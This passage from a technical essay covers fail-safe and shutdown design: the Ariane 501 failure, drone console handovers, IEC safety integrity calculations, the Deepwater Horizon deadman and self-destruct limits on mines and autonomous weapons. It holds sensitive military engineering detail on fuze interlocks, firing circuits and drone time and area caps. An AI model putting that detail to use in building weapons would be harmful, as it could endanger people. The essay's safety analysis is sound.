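Both units were still running a routine that aligned them before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but the designers had kept it from Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it. The designers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four but not the other three, including this one, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and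 believed the values would stay within range.

The specification required a unit to report any software error, store the details and shut down. The standby unit did so first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. Shutting down would have suited a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still have been working. But both units were running the same software and processing the same number, so the second unit gave no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The main computer had no working unit to switch to and treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

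The limit that stopped the units worked like a plausibility check based on Ariane 4, and it rejected a number that was correct for Ariane 5. The main computer then accepted an orientation that it should have rejected. If the rocket could turn by at most 10 degrees a second, for example, it could turn by only about 0.7 degrees in one 72-millisecond data cycle, so a sudden jump of 20 degrees would have to be false. Rejecting the data would probably not have saved the flight, however, because the computer had no other source to steer by. The inquiry considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped.

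The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. This would probably have saved the rocket, because the faulty routine played no part in steering. The recommendation is riskier as a general rule, because a poor estimate can be worse than none if the receiving computer treats it as reliable. A sensor that has detected an error should mark its data as doubtful, and the receiving computer needs a rule for using such data.

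### Choosing between two controllers

When two working controllers give different orders, each order may pass every check described so far. The machine then needs a rule for which order to follow.

When controllers give contradictory orders, the simplest rule is to follow the latest one, but a slow network can deliver an old order last. Ranking the controllers avoids this problem but gives no protection when the senior one is wrong. Designers can also make the system follow the safer order, so that any "cease fire" overrides any permission to fire. This suits a turret guarding a fence, although one faulty console could then disable the turret. The safer-order rule would not help with the reactor's vent valve, because neither open nor closed is always safer.

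Another option is to let only one controller hold authority at a time and have the machine ignore the rest. This prevents contradictions but leaves the machine without commands if the holder fails, so the authority should expire. A former holder that has not been notified of its replacement may also recover and send old orders.

Something similar started the Amazon outage. Several independent copies of a program kept the database's network address up to date by applying numbered plans. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, but then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted as out of date. That left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

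The first copy had checked the number too early. Numbered commands are safe only if the receiver checks the number at the moment it acts. A turret should compare a permission with the latest "cease fire" immediately before firing, rather than rely on a comparison the console made ten seconds earlier.

### Passing control between consoles

Even when everyone agrees who should be in control, transferring it can cause an accident. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large drone that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the Mexican border, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was injured. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US transport accident investigators to the agency, explains how a working drone lost engine power.

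The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On whichever console was flying the drone, one lever controlled the fuel valve, opening it when pushed forward and closing it in the middle position. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera, and operators usually left it in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control to the camera console without following the checklist, which required the levers to match first. The camera console's lever was in the middle, so the switch shut off the drone's fuel.

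The pilot noticed the drone losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, and the same warning tone sounded for every kind of fault. The pilot suspected that this console might have frozen too and put the drone into its lost-link routine. The drone followed the stored route as it glided down, but the routine could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine. The console was working, and the investigators concluded that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

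The NTSB gave the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor as the probable cause, but the design and maintenance seem at least as important. A similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard had lost its engine in the same way in 2004, though its crew restarted it. The two consoles that controlled the Predator B had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the crash. After the last of these failures, staff swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles, which may just have moved the fault to the backup.

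Other transfers failed because of how the new console was set up. U.S. Air Force investigators found that an MQ-9, the military version of the same drone, crashed in Nevada in December 2012 after staff misconfigured the throttle while converting its console from an older model, so that the lever commanded reverse thrust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate* reports that a second crew took over another MQ-9 in November 2015 without calibrating their equipment for that model. That aircraft also went into reverse thrust and stalled. According to the U.S. Air Force inquiry, the original crew had to steer it into empty ground.

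The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how an MQ-9 drone crashed at Kanoya, Japan, on 22 August 2023 after regaining a lost control link. The drone lost the link three seconds after touching down, correctly detected the loss, went to full power and took off again by itself. The link returned 15 seconds after it had failed, and control passed automatically to the pilot's console, where the throttle was still at idle from the landing. The drone stalled four seconds later and hit the runway, a loss of $21.5 million. Investigators blamed the lost link and the crew, who should have matched the throttle to the drone's setting or switched off the ground antenna. The crew did break procedure, but a design that relies on people remembering to adjust the throttle within 15 seconds will sometimes fail.

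These accidents suggest that before control passes to a new console, the aircraft should confirm that the console is configured and calibrated for that aircraft model, then compare the console's levers with its own current settings. After Nogales, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers did not match, but the NTSB could not assess the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. A block could leave the aircraft with no controller if the first console has failed. It may be better to transfer control but hold each setting until the pilot moves the new lever through the matching position.

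Someone at the new console should also have to accept control. With this rule, the drone at Kanoya would have kept climbing after the link returned until the pilot was ready. Once control has passed, the drone should ignore the old console, which might recover and send outdated commands. The new pilot needs to see immediately whether the engine is running and the drone is responding, and should be able to undo the transfer if not.

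The last check is what the backup takes over from the old controller. In Ohio, the backup server received a program that had already stalled. In the Nogales crash, the second console did not receive the crucial setting, an open fuel valve. A transfer should preserve the machine's state, such as its throttle setting or a "cease fire" still in force, but the backup should run its own fresh copy of the software.

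## Building a shutdown function that works on demand

Detecting a failed controller is useful only if something then acts on it. In a plant, this is usually a safety instrumented system, which is separate from normal control and shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for these systems. Its standard for process plants, IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2016), sets requirements meant to let owners trust the system to bring a process to a safe state and keep it there. This is hard because the equipment may sit idle for ten years and then have to work the first time.

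### Sensor, logic and final device

In a safety instrumented system, a sensor takes a measurement, a logic unit determines whether it indicates danger, and a final device, often a valve, acts on the process.

Suppose the reactor uses the better catalyst described earlier, so the unreacted ingredient can heat the batch by at most 30 degrees once feeding stops. Its safety system could be an extra thermometer, a small logic unit and an extra valve in the feed pipe. At 90 degrees the logic unit cuts the current to the valve and a spring closes it. The batch then reaches at most 120 degrees, below the 130 at which it becomes dangerous.

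The chain fails if any part of it fails. Some failures are obvious at once, such as a broken wire that trips the plant. Dangerous undetected failures are worse, because the function can no longer act and nobody knows. With invented but plausible rates, the thermometer might fail this way 0.6 times in a million hours, the logic unit 0.1 times and the valve 1.3 times, which makes 2 for the whole chain. Even a perfect logic unit would only reduce the total to 1.9. The money is better spent on the valve, because a valve that stays in one position for months tends to stick.

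The safety system needs its own thermometer because it exists to catch failures of normal control. If both systems shared one thermometer and it slipped out of the liquid, both would receive the same false reading, and the safety system would never trip. The safety system also needs its own valve, because a feed valve that has stuck open cannot stop the feed. Separation also lets engineers change the control software every month without touching the safety logic. It makes attacks harder too, although some attackers have targeted safety controllers directly.

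### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 (the general standard) and IEC 61511 grade safety functions by their probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that a function fails when it has to act. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Equivalent downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 88 to 876 hours |
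| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 9 to 88 hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 53 minutes to 9 hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 5 to 53 minutes |

These ranges apply to functions that are called on no more than about once a year. For functions called on more often, such as a turret's "cease fire", the standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

Owners choose a level by working backwards from how often they will accept an accident. Suppose the reactor's normal control fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the owners will accept an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. The safety system can then fail on at most one demand in 1,000, so they need SIL 3. This calculation doesn't hold if one computer runs both the normal control and the safety system, because the failure that creates the demand also disables the safety system.

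IEC (2010) published the second and current edition of IEC 61508 in April of that year. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 2 will contain requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC. In Part 1, IEC has clarified how the scope treats artificial intelligence, human factors and security, but the related requirements cover little beyond hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 Part 1, with a 2017 amendment.

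### One channel, tested once a year

Engineers call a complete chain that can do the job alone a channel. Let λ be its rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test that finds everything working, the chance that the channel is broken is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as the result is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and the next test brings it back to zero. Since a demand can arrive at any moment, the relevant figure is the average height of that line:

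Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

With 2 failures per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0088, which is within SIL 2. Testing the same equipment every three years raises it to about 0.026, which is within SIL 1.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that the same number is also the average share of time that the function is down. With the yearly test, that is about 77 hours a year. They add that the number does not depend on how often demands arrive, so infrequent demands do not justify a poor figure.

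The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but real tests seldom do. A technician may check that the feed valve closes but not that it closes tightly against full pressure. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) counts the faults a test misses as "residual" failures in its calculations. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and they remain until the owners replace the equipment after ten years, the single channel's figure nearly doubles to 0.017. This drops the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though its test records look perfect.

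### Two channels, three channels and the shared cause

The obvious improvement is to add a second channel, which for the reactor means another thermometer, logic unit and feed valve. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the plant, so the function fails only if both are broken. Adding only thermometers would leave a single valve, which by itself contributes 0.0057.

The chance that two independent channels are both broken at time t is (λt)². Averaged over the interval, this is (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.0001. Squaring 0.0088 would give too low an answer, because the chance of being broken peaks for both channels at the same time, just before the test. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two channels must agree before the plant trips, so the function fails if two are broken. There are three pairs, which makes the average three times higher, about 0.0003.

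Both results assume that the channels fail independently. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, adds a term for common-cause failures, equal to the single channel's figure multiplied by the share of failures that affect the channels together. With a 5% share, this term is 0.05 × 0.0088, or about 0.00044. The totals become about 0.0005 for one-out-of-two and 0.0007 for two-out-of-three, and most of each total comes from common-cause failures. More channels would barely help, since the figure would still be about 0.00044 with three channels, any one of which could trip the plant.

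It is debatable whether the common-cause term should be the same for every arrangement. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that in the Norwegian PDS method the term includes a factor that depends on the voting. Three channels contain more pairs that a shared cause could disable than two do. If that factor were 2 for two-out-of-three, the total would be about 0.0012, and the function would be back in SIL 2.

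The 5% is an estimate. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives such shares from operating experience and includes checklists for particular kinds of equipment. A designer who copies a share from a different kind of equipment may set it several times too low. The share was in effect 100% for the software error that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

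Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes sudden shocks, which disable the channels at once, from stresses such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wear them out over time. Separate cable routes and power supplies help against lightning or fire. Making the channels different works better against slow stresses and design mistakes. For example, one channel can measure temperature and the other pressure, with valves from two manufacturers.

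Another cheap improvement is to test the two channels six months apart instead of on the same day. If the crew also checks the other channel whenever it finds one broken, a shared fault stays hidden for six months at most. The figure for one-out-of-two falls from about 0.0005 to 0.0003 without new equipment. Staggering the tests also prevents a tired technician from making the same mistake on both channels in one afternoon.

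### False trips and why people bypass protection

Each arrangement also has its own rate of spurious trips. Suppose each channel gives a false trip signal once in 10 years, a crew repairs the channel within a day, and the same proportion of false signals, 5%, have a shared cause.

| Channels needed to trip | Chance of missing a real demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
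| Either of two | 0.0005 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.017 | One in 200 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0007 | One in 200 years |

The pattern is the same as for the officers who had to act on a launch order. Two-out-of-three voting gives up a little protection for far fewer false trips, so it is popular in plants where a shutdown is expensive. Lundteigen (2007), in *PDS method*, treats lost production as something to calculate alongside lost safety. That seems right even for an owner who cares only about safety, because each false trip forces a restart, and restarts can be dangerous.

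False trips also change how people treat the system. A plant with 40 such functions, each of which can be tripped by either of two channels, would have about eight false trips a year. Each one stops production, and somebody has to explain it to a manager. After a few years, operators have learned that a trip usually means a bad sensor. Bypassing the function then looks like common sense, whether by fitting a wire across the contacts or by setting a software value so that the trip cannot act, but it is much more dangerous than it appears. If a function is bypassed for just four days a year, the bypass alone adds about 0.011 to its probability of failure, about 20 times the 0.0005 that the second channel was meant to achieve.

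Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, testified in July 2010 that the rig's general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice, since hundreds of local alarms could otherwise have set off the general alarm over minor faults.

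Plants need bypasses, for example to test a sensor without stopping production. A good bypass expires automatically, stays visible on the operators' screen and needs a second person's approval. But these rules don't prevent false trips, and people will find ways round them if the trips continue. It is better to repair or replace the sensor that causes the trips.

### The Deepwater Horizon's deadman

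On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of devices for closing the well, stood on the seabed about 1,500 metres below. Its blind shear rams, a pair of steel blocks, could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic emergency function, called a deadman, should have closed the rams when the rig lost contact with the blowout preventer.

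The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes how the function worked. The preventer had two control pods, blue and yellow, with two computers in each. Once the crew had armed the function, each computer checked for three conditions: no power or communication from the rig, no communication with the other pod, and no hydraulic pressure from the rig. If all three were met, any of the four computers could open a valve, and stored hydraulic fluid would drive the rams shut. The design was energise-to-trip, meaning it needed electrical power to act, so it depended on batteries in the pods.

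The explosions probably created all three conditions within minutes. A few minutes later, somebody on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the same rams, but nothing happened. Oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months.

Both pods had faults. In the blue pod, the 27-volt battery that powered the valves was too weak to open them. Nobody had replaced it since November 2007, although the manufacturer, Cameron, recommended a new one after a year of use. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames missing or disconnected wires, which apparently gave the pod a false indication that the rig's power had failed, so it ran on its battery until the battery was empty.

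In the yellow pod, the valve that controlled the shear rams had two coils, either of which could open it. Somebody had wired one backwards, so when both received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. But each coil took its command from a different computer, and one of those computers had a failing 9-volt battery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that this battery was probably too weak to work in the cold at the seabed. On this account, the deadman worked on 20 April because the weak battery kept current from one coil, which allowed the other to open the valve.

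Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), an earlier study by a Norwegian company that the US government hired, concluded instead that the rams most likely closed on the morning of 22 April, when an underwater robot cut a plunger, which triggered another emergency function. It could not rule out 20 April. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board rejects a third theory, from Transocean, that the blue pod fired successfully on 20 April and its battery ran down afterwards.

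The later account has more evidence. When Det Norske Veritas tested the yellow pod's valve, the results were inconsistent. A second round of tests showed that the results had been misleading because the test equipment's switches sent current to both coils when the testers chose one, and to only one when they chose both. The argument still depends on the state of a small battery on a day when nobody measured it, so the date remains uncertain.

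The investigators agree that the shear rams did not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and was pressed against one side of the hole, partly beyond the reach of the blades. The rams squeezed part of the pipe between them and could not close fully. The investigators disagree about what bent the pipe. Det Norske Veritas attributes the buckling to the force of the flowing oil and gas, which pushed a thick joint in the pipe up against a closed seal. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculates that the flow alone was too weak. It attributes the buckling to the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe after the crew closed a different set of rams, which sealed around the pipe and stopped the flow at about 21:47. If so, the shear rams then made matters worse by puncturing the pipe and letting the well flow again.

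On either explanation, perfect batteries and wiring would not have saved the well. They might have if the pipe bent only after the fire had destroyed its support, under the weight of the pipe and equipment above, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers unlikely but cannot exclude. A deadman that worked immediately might then have closed on the pipe while it was still straight. Another weakness of the final device was that, except on the day of the accident, the crew had done all the rig's drilling with thicker pipe than Cameron rated these rams to cut.

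### The tests nobody ran

At the time of the accident, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required anyone to test the deadman. Crews tested the shear rams every week, but with a low-pressure command that went through a different valve. Cameron and Transocean both had a procedure for rebuilt valves that included sending current to both coils at once. That test would have exposed the reversed wiring in seconds, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had done it.

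The λT ÷ 2 formula does not cover a valve that somebody wired backwards. That valve's probability of failure is 100% from the day it enters service until a test finds the mistake. This is why the IEC standards also contain rules on design, competence and checking.

Regulators made deadman tests compulsory after the accident, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the usual method can miss failed computers. The crew cuts off power and hydraulics and checks whether the rams close. Since any of the four computers can close them, the test succeeds even if three have failed. Suppose a simpler system has two channels with the failure rate used above and is tested only as a whole. If it passes every test for ten years, there is still about a 28% chance that only one channel works. Cameron's factory test avoids this problem by running each computer separately. It also cuts the power first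 in one run and the hydraulics first in the next, which would have revealed the blue pod's wiring fault.

Even a thorough test does not include cutting a pipe, because that can damage the blades. A Norwegian industry guideline requires SIL 2 for sealing around a pipe and for sealing an open hole, but sets no level for cutting a pipe and sealing the well. Det Norske Veritas recommended that the industry check its backup systems for common-cause failures and find a way to confirm the position of the rams in an emergency. In April 2010, the robots' operators could not quickly tell whether the rams had closed.

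### Fuzes and firing circuits

Weapon designers have long used independent safety features, mostly to prevent an explosion rather than to stop a process. The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two in a munition's fuze, each able to prevent accidental arming on its own and each released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, a barrier typically keeps the sensitive detonator out of line with the main charge, and two locks hold the barrier in place. The violent acceleration in the gun barrel releases one lock, and the shell's spin releases the other. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but no sustained spin, so it stays unarmed.

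The standard allows at most one accidental arming in a million before firing. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, the pair meets that limit exactly. If just 5% of the failures had a shared cause, accidental arming would be about 50 times as likely, which is why the locks must depend on different physical conditions.

Small drones make this harder. An electric drone takes off gently and does not spin, so its fuze has to detect a real launch in other ways, such as by measuring airspeed together with distance flown. Many improvised drones in Ukraine have used a simpler trigger, in which two bare wires touch on impact and complete the circuit. If one wire is bent, they can touch too early and set off the charge, killing the crew.

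For the turret, the equivalent of a safety instrumented system is a firing circuit that needs continuous permission. Current reaches the firing mechanism only while several switches in series are closed: one that stays closed only while the operator keeps renewing permission, one that opens when the gun leaves its arc, and one that opens on a "cease fire" order. If a switch loses its signal, a spring opens it and the gun cannot fire, whatever command the turret's computer sends. A permission stored only in the computer's memory is much weaker, because the program that reads it may be the one that has failed.

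If this circuit had only one relay, it would fail when that relay welded shut, as in the earlier analysis. Two relays in series solve that problem if the turret checks them separately before each watch, by opening one at a time and confirming that the current stops. Checking them together would hide a welded relay, just as whole-system tests can hide a dead pod. The circuit should also cut power to the motors that turn the gun, if a brake then holds the gun still.

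A broken wire anywhere in this circuit stops the gun from firing. For a turret that shoots down rockets, the designers could use three permission channels and require permission from any two, so that one broken wire neither disarms the gun nor leaves it firing.

### Destroying a stray missile

Test ranges need a way to stop a missile, rocket or large drone that flies off course. They usually use a flight-termination system, which cuts the engine or breaks up the vehicle with explosive charges. American ranges generally require the system's receivers and batteries to be separate from the vehicle's guidance, and its important parts to be duplicated. The customary target is 99.9% reliability, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, though that figure is difficult to demonstrate.

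Designers also have to decide what the system does if it loses the range's signal. Destroying the vehicle is sensible for a target drone over an empty sea, but if the same rule applied to a rocket that had just left the pad, a brief radio fault would drop burning fuel on the launch site. Some newer systems avoid the radio link by using a separate onboard computer, which tracks the vehicle's position and fires the charges if the vehicle crosses a boundary that the range set in advance.

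SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, carried such a system on its first full test flight on 20 April 2023. When the rocket lost control, the computer sent the destruct command and the detonators fired. Starship kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up, because the charges had not damaged its tanks enough. The sensors and logic had worked, but, as at Macondo, the final device was not strong enough. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

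## Limiting how long an unattended weapon stays dangerous

Test range staff can destroy a stray missile because they have set up radars and receivers and kept the sea below empty. A naval mine that has broken its mooring in a storm has no radio, and nobody knows where it is, so only a mechanism inside the mine can make it harmless.

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the fighting ended. In response, governments adopted Hague Convention VIII in 1907. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

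Simple mechanisms can meet all three rules. The pull of the mooring cable can hold a mine's firing switch closed, so that a spring opens the switch if the cable breaks. A torpedo can flood and sink at the end of its run. An unanchored mine needs a clock, and the safe choice is to start it when the mine enters the water, because the mine cannot detect when its layer sails away. The time limit also limits the area in which the mine is dangerous, since in a current of one knot it drifts less than two kilometres before it becomes harmless.

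The convention has large gaps. A mine that stays anchored can remain dangerous for years, because governments promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. The rules apply only if every country in the war has joined the convention. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* notes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise instead of to contact. It concludes that the convention nevertheless shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through long practice. The mechanisms meant to make a mine harmless when it breaks loose can also fail. In September 2022 a drifting mine that had probably broken loose from its mooring damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea.

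### Clocks, boundaries and counters

A clock is the most dependable limit, provided that it has power and a clear starting point. A quartz clock gains or loses only about a minute in 30 days. A restart is more dangerous than this drift, because a drone with a two-hour limit may begin its count again if its computer resets in flight. Designers can prevent this by storing the elapsed time in memory that survives a loss of power. They should also count seconds since launch instead of reading the date from navigation satellites, since a false signal could set the date back. Timers without electronics are much less exact. The Soviet PFM-1S, a small mine scattered by aircraft and artillery, destroys itself between one and 40 hours after landing, depending partly on the temperature.

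A boundary works only while the weapon can reliably estimate its position, and the jammer that cuts the command link often blocks satellite navigation too. Suppose a drone must stay inside a square 10 kilometres on a side. Without satellites, it estimates its position from motion sensors, with an error that grows by up to two kilometres an hour. After one hour, it must keep two kilometres from every edge to guarantee that it stays inside, which leaves 36 of the original 100 square kilometres. After two and a half hours, no safe area is left, and the drone should abandon its mission. Matching camera images to a stored map can slow the growth of the error, though not over open water or fresh snow.

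False satellite signals are worse than none, because the drone may cross the boundary while its computer still shows it well inside. Comparing the satellite position with the position calculated from its motion sensors will expose a sudden jump but may miss a slow drift. If the two disagree, designers should have the drone respond as if it were outside the boundary.

Capping the number of attacks a weapon can make requires only a counter. A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, and a gun's crew can set a cap by loading less ammunition. A cap limits the harm from bad choices of target, though it doesn't improve those choices. In the earlier example of a drone searching among civilian traffic, about ten of its 15 targets were wrong, and a cap of three attacks would have reduced that number to about two.

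A cap on attacks is harder to enforce when a swarm shares it. If 20 drones are allowed five attacks in total, they need radio links to keep a common count, and when those links fail, each drone might act as though attacks remain. It is safer to arm only five of the drones before launch and use the rest as scouts or decoys. The commander then loses an attack whenever one of the five crashes, but that seems acceptable because the limit still works under jamming.

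### Fuel and batteries

No software fault can remove the limit set by fuel, but that limit still leaves a large area within reach. A drone with 30 minutes of fuel at 120 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 60 kilometres, a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. This is more than 100 times the area of the square.

Battery life is an even looser limit on how long a weapon stays dangerous if the weapon can wait on the ground. Both sides in Ukraine land small drones beside roads to ambush vehicles, usually with a pilot watching through the camera. A drone with a 150-watt-hour battery that uses 450 watts in flight can stay up for 20 minutes. On the ground, with only a camera and a small computer drawing 3 watts, the same battery would last 50 hours, or less if the drone keeps enough charge to take off. A designer who relied on flight time to limit the danger could underestimate how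 long it lasts by a factor of up to 150.

Gravity can limit a weapon's search to about a minute. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that hang from parachutes and scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall. If they find none, they destroy themselves. Nobody can recall them, but they search only a few hectares and can attack at most once each.

### Thirty days and 120 days

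When a weapon reaches its limit, it still contains explosive. International law distinguishes three ways of dealing with this. Self-destruction blows the weapon up. Self-neutralisation uses a mechanism to make it inoperable, for example by moving the detonator out of line with the main charge. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good.

Self-destruction leaves the least behind, but the explosion can kill someone nearby. Self-deactivation is quiet and needs no moving parts, but the dead weapon looks exactly like a live one, so a farmer still can't use the field, and somebody may salvage the explosive. Self-deactivation also works only if the fuze needs electricity, so a flat battery won't disable a mine with a spring-driven striker. If a drone's firing circuit stores charge in a capacitor, it can stay live after the battery dies, so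 the designers should add a resistor to drain it. If the voltage halves every minute, less than a thousandth of the original voltage remains after ten minutes.

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines, requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation in anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery deliver from a distance. Manufacturers must design these mines so that at most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation backup, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

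If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 of those may still work after 120 days. The backup may therefore fail in only 1% of the mines that don't self-destruct (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If the self-destruct mechanism failed only 2% of the time, the backup could fail in 5% of the remaining mines and the mines would still comply.

The calculation is valid only if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons. A dead battery stops the self-destruct clock but also deactivates the mine. A stopped clock is dangerous when the battery still powers the sensor and the fuze, especially if the stopped electronics draw so little current that the battery lasts months longer than planned. If 2% of self-destruct failures also stopped the backup from working, those failures alone would leave 20 working mines, twice the limit.

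The same protocol lets an army lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if it marks and fences the area, posts guards to watch it, and clears the mines before abandoning it. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible".

### How often self-destruction fails

Field results have been much worse than test results. In a 2002 report on the 1991 Gulf War, the US General Accounting Office found that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 12 should have been left. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977.

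The mines the contractor found were at least 1.7% of all those used. The protocol did not exist in 1991, but 1.7% would have been well within its 10% limit. The stricter limit would have allowed at most 118 mines to be still working after 120 days, or about 6% of those the contractor found. It is unclear whether the mines would have met it, because the count does not show how many had flat batteries. The clearance crews had to treat them all as live.

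Firing-range tests had suggested that about 1% of M85s, Israeli bomblets with a self-destruct device, would fail to explode. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), a study for Norwegian People's Aid, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in Lebanon from the 2006 war and estimated that 5% to 10% had failed. At that rate, an artillery shell carrying 49 of them would leave roughly two to five unexploded. Apparently the self-destruct device started only if the bomblet armed properly as it fell, so if a bomblet tumbled badly, both its main fuze and its self-destruct device could fail.

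The M85 results would still fall within a 10% limit on self-destruct failures, but the bomblet had no backup. If a backup had worked in 99% of the cases where self-destruction failed, only 0.05% to 0.1% of the bomblets would have stayed dangerous. A limited design budget is probably better spent on an independent backup than on a slightly more reliable self-destruct device.

### The "and/or" in the Geneva text

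Amended Protocol II belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. An expert group drafted possible rules and revised them after each round of talks. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. States would also define a perimeter and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. This last measure protects the other limits, since a two-hour limit is useless if the software can extend it.

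These ideas predate December. *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (Minor and Moyes, 2025) had already listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of meaningful control. It also called for users to understand a weapon and its likely effects in the place where they use it. An officer cannot choose a safe number of hours without knowing what the weapon might do in that time.

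For a weapon that has to be stopped, the December text says that states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or incorporate self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms". The "and/or" means that a drone may have a remote off switch, a built-in mechanism, or both. A drone with only the off switch meets this measure, but it cannot be deactivated if its signal is jammed. One with only a built-in mechanism will stop eventually, but nobody can stop it sooner when a truce begins or an ambulance arrives.

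The limit on duration closes part of this gap, provided designers build it into the weapon rather than leave it to the operator. Changing "and/or" to "and" would close it completely, but armies would object to the cost of fitting every cheap drone with two mechanisms.

| Rule | Weapon | When it must be harmless | Must it have a backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Unanchored contact mine | One hour after its layer loses control | No |
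| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Anti-personnel mine delivered from a distance | 90% within 30 days, 99.9% within 120 | Yes |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Anti-vehicle mine delivered from a distance | When it no longer serves its military purpose | As far as feasible |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Sensor-guided submunitions exempt from the ban | No deadline | Yes |
| Negotiating text (December 2025) | Lethal autonomous weapon | No deadline, only "timely" | No |

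The Convention on Cluster Munitions is the closest precedent because the submunitions it exempts choose their own targets. Each submunition must have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature, and each munition must contain fewer than ten of them.

The right time limit depends on the type of target. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank remains a military target all day, but the bus may be one for only 20 minutes. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A weapon that searched for buses would need such a short time limit that it would have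 little advantage over a person choosing the target.

### What the experts adopted in September

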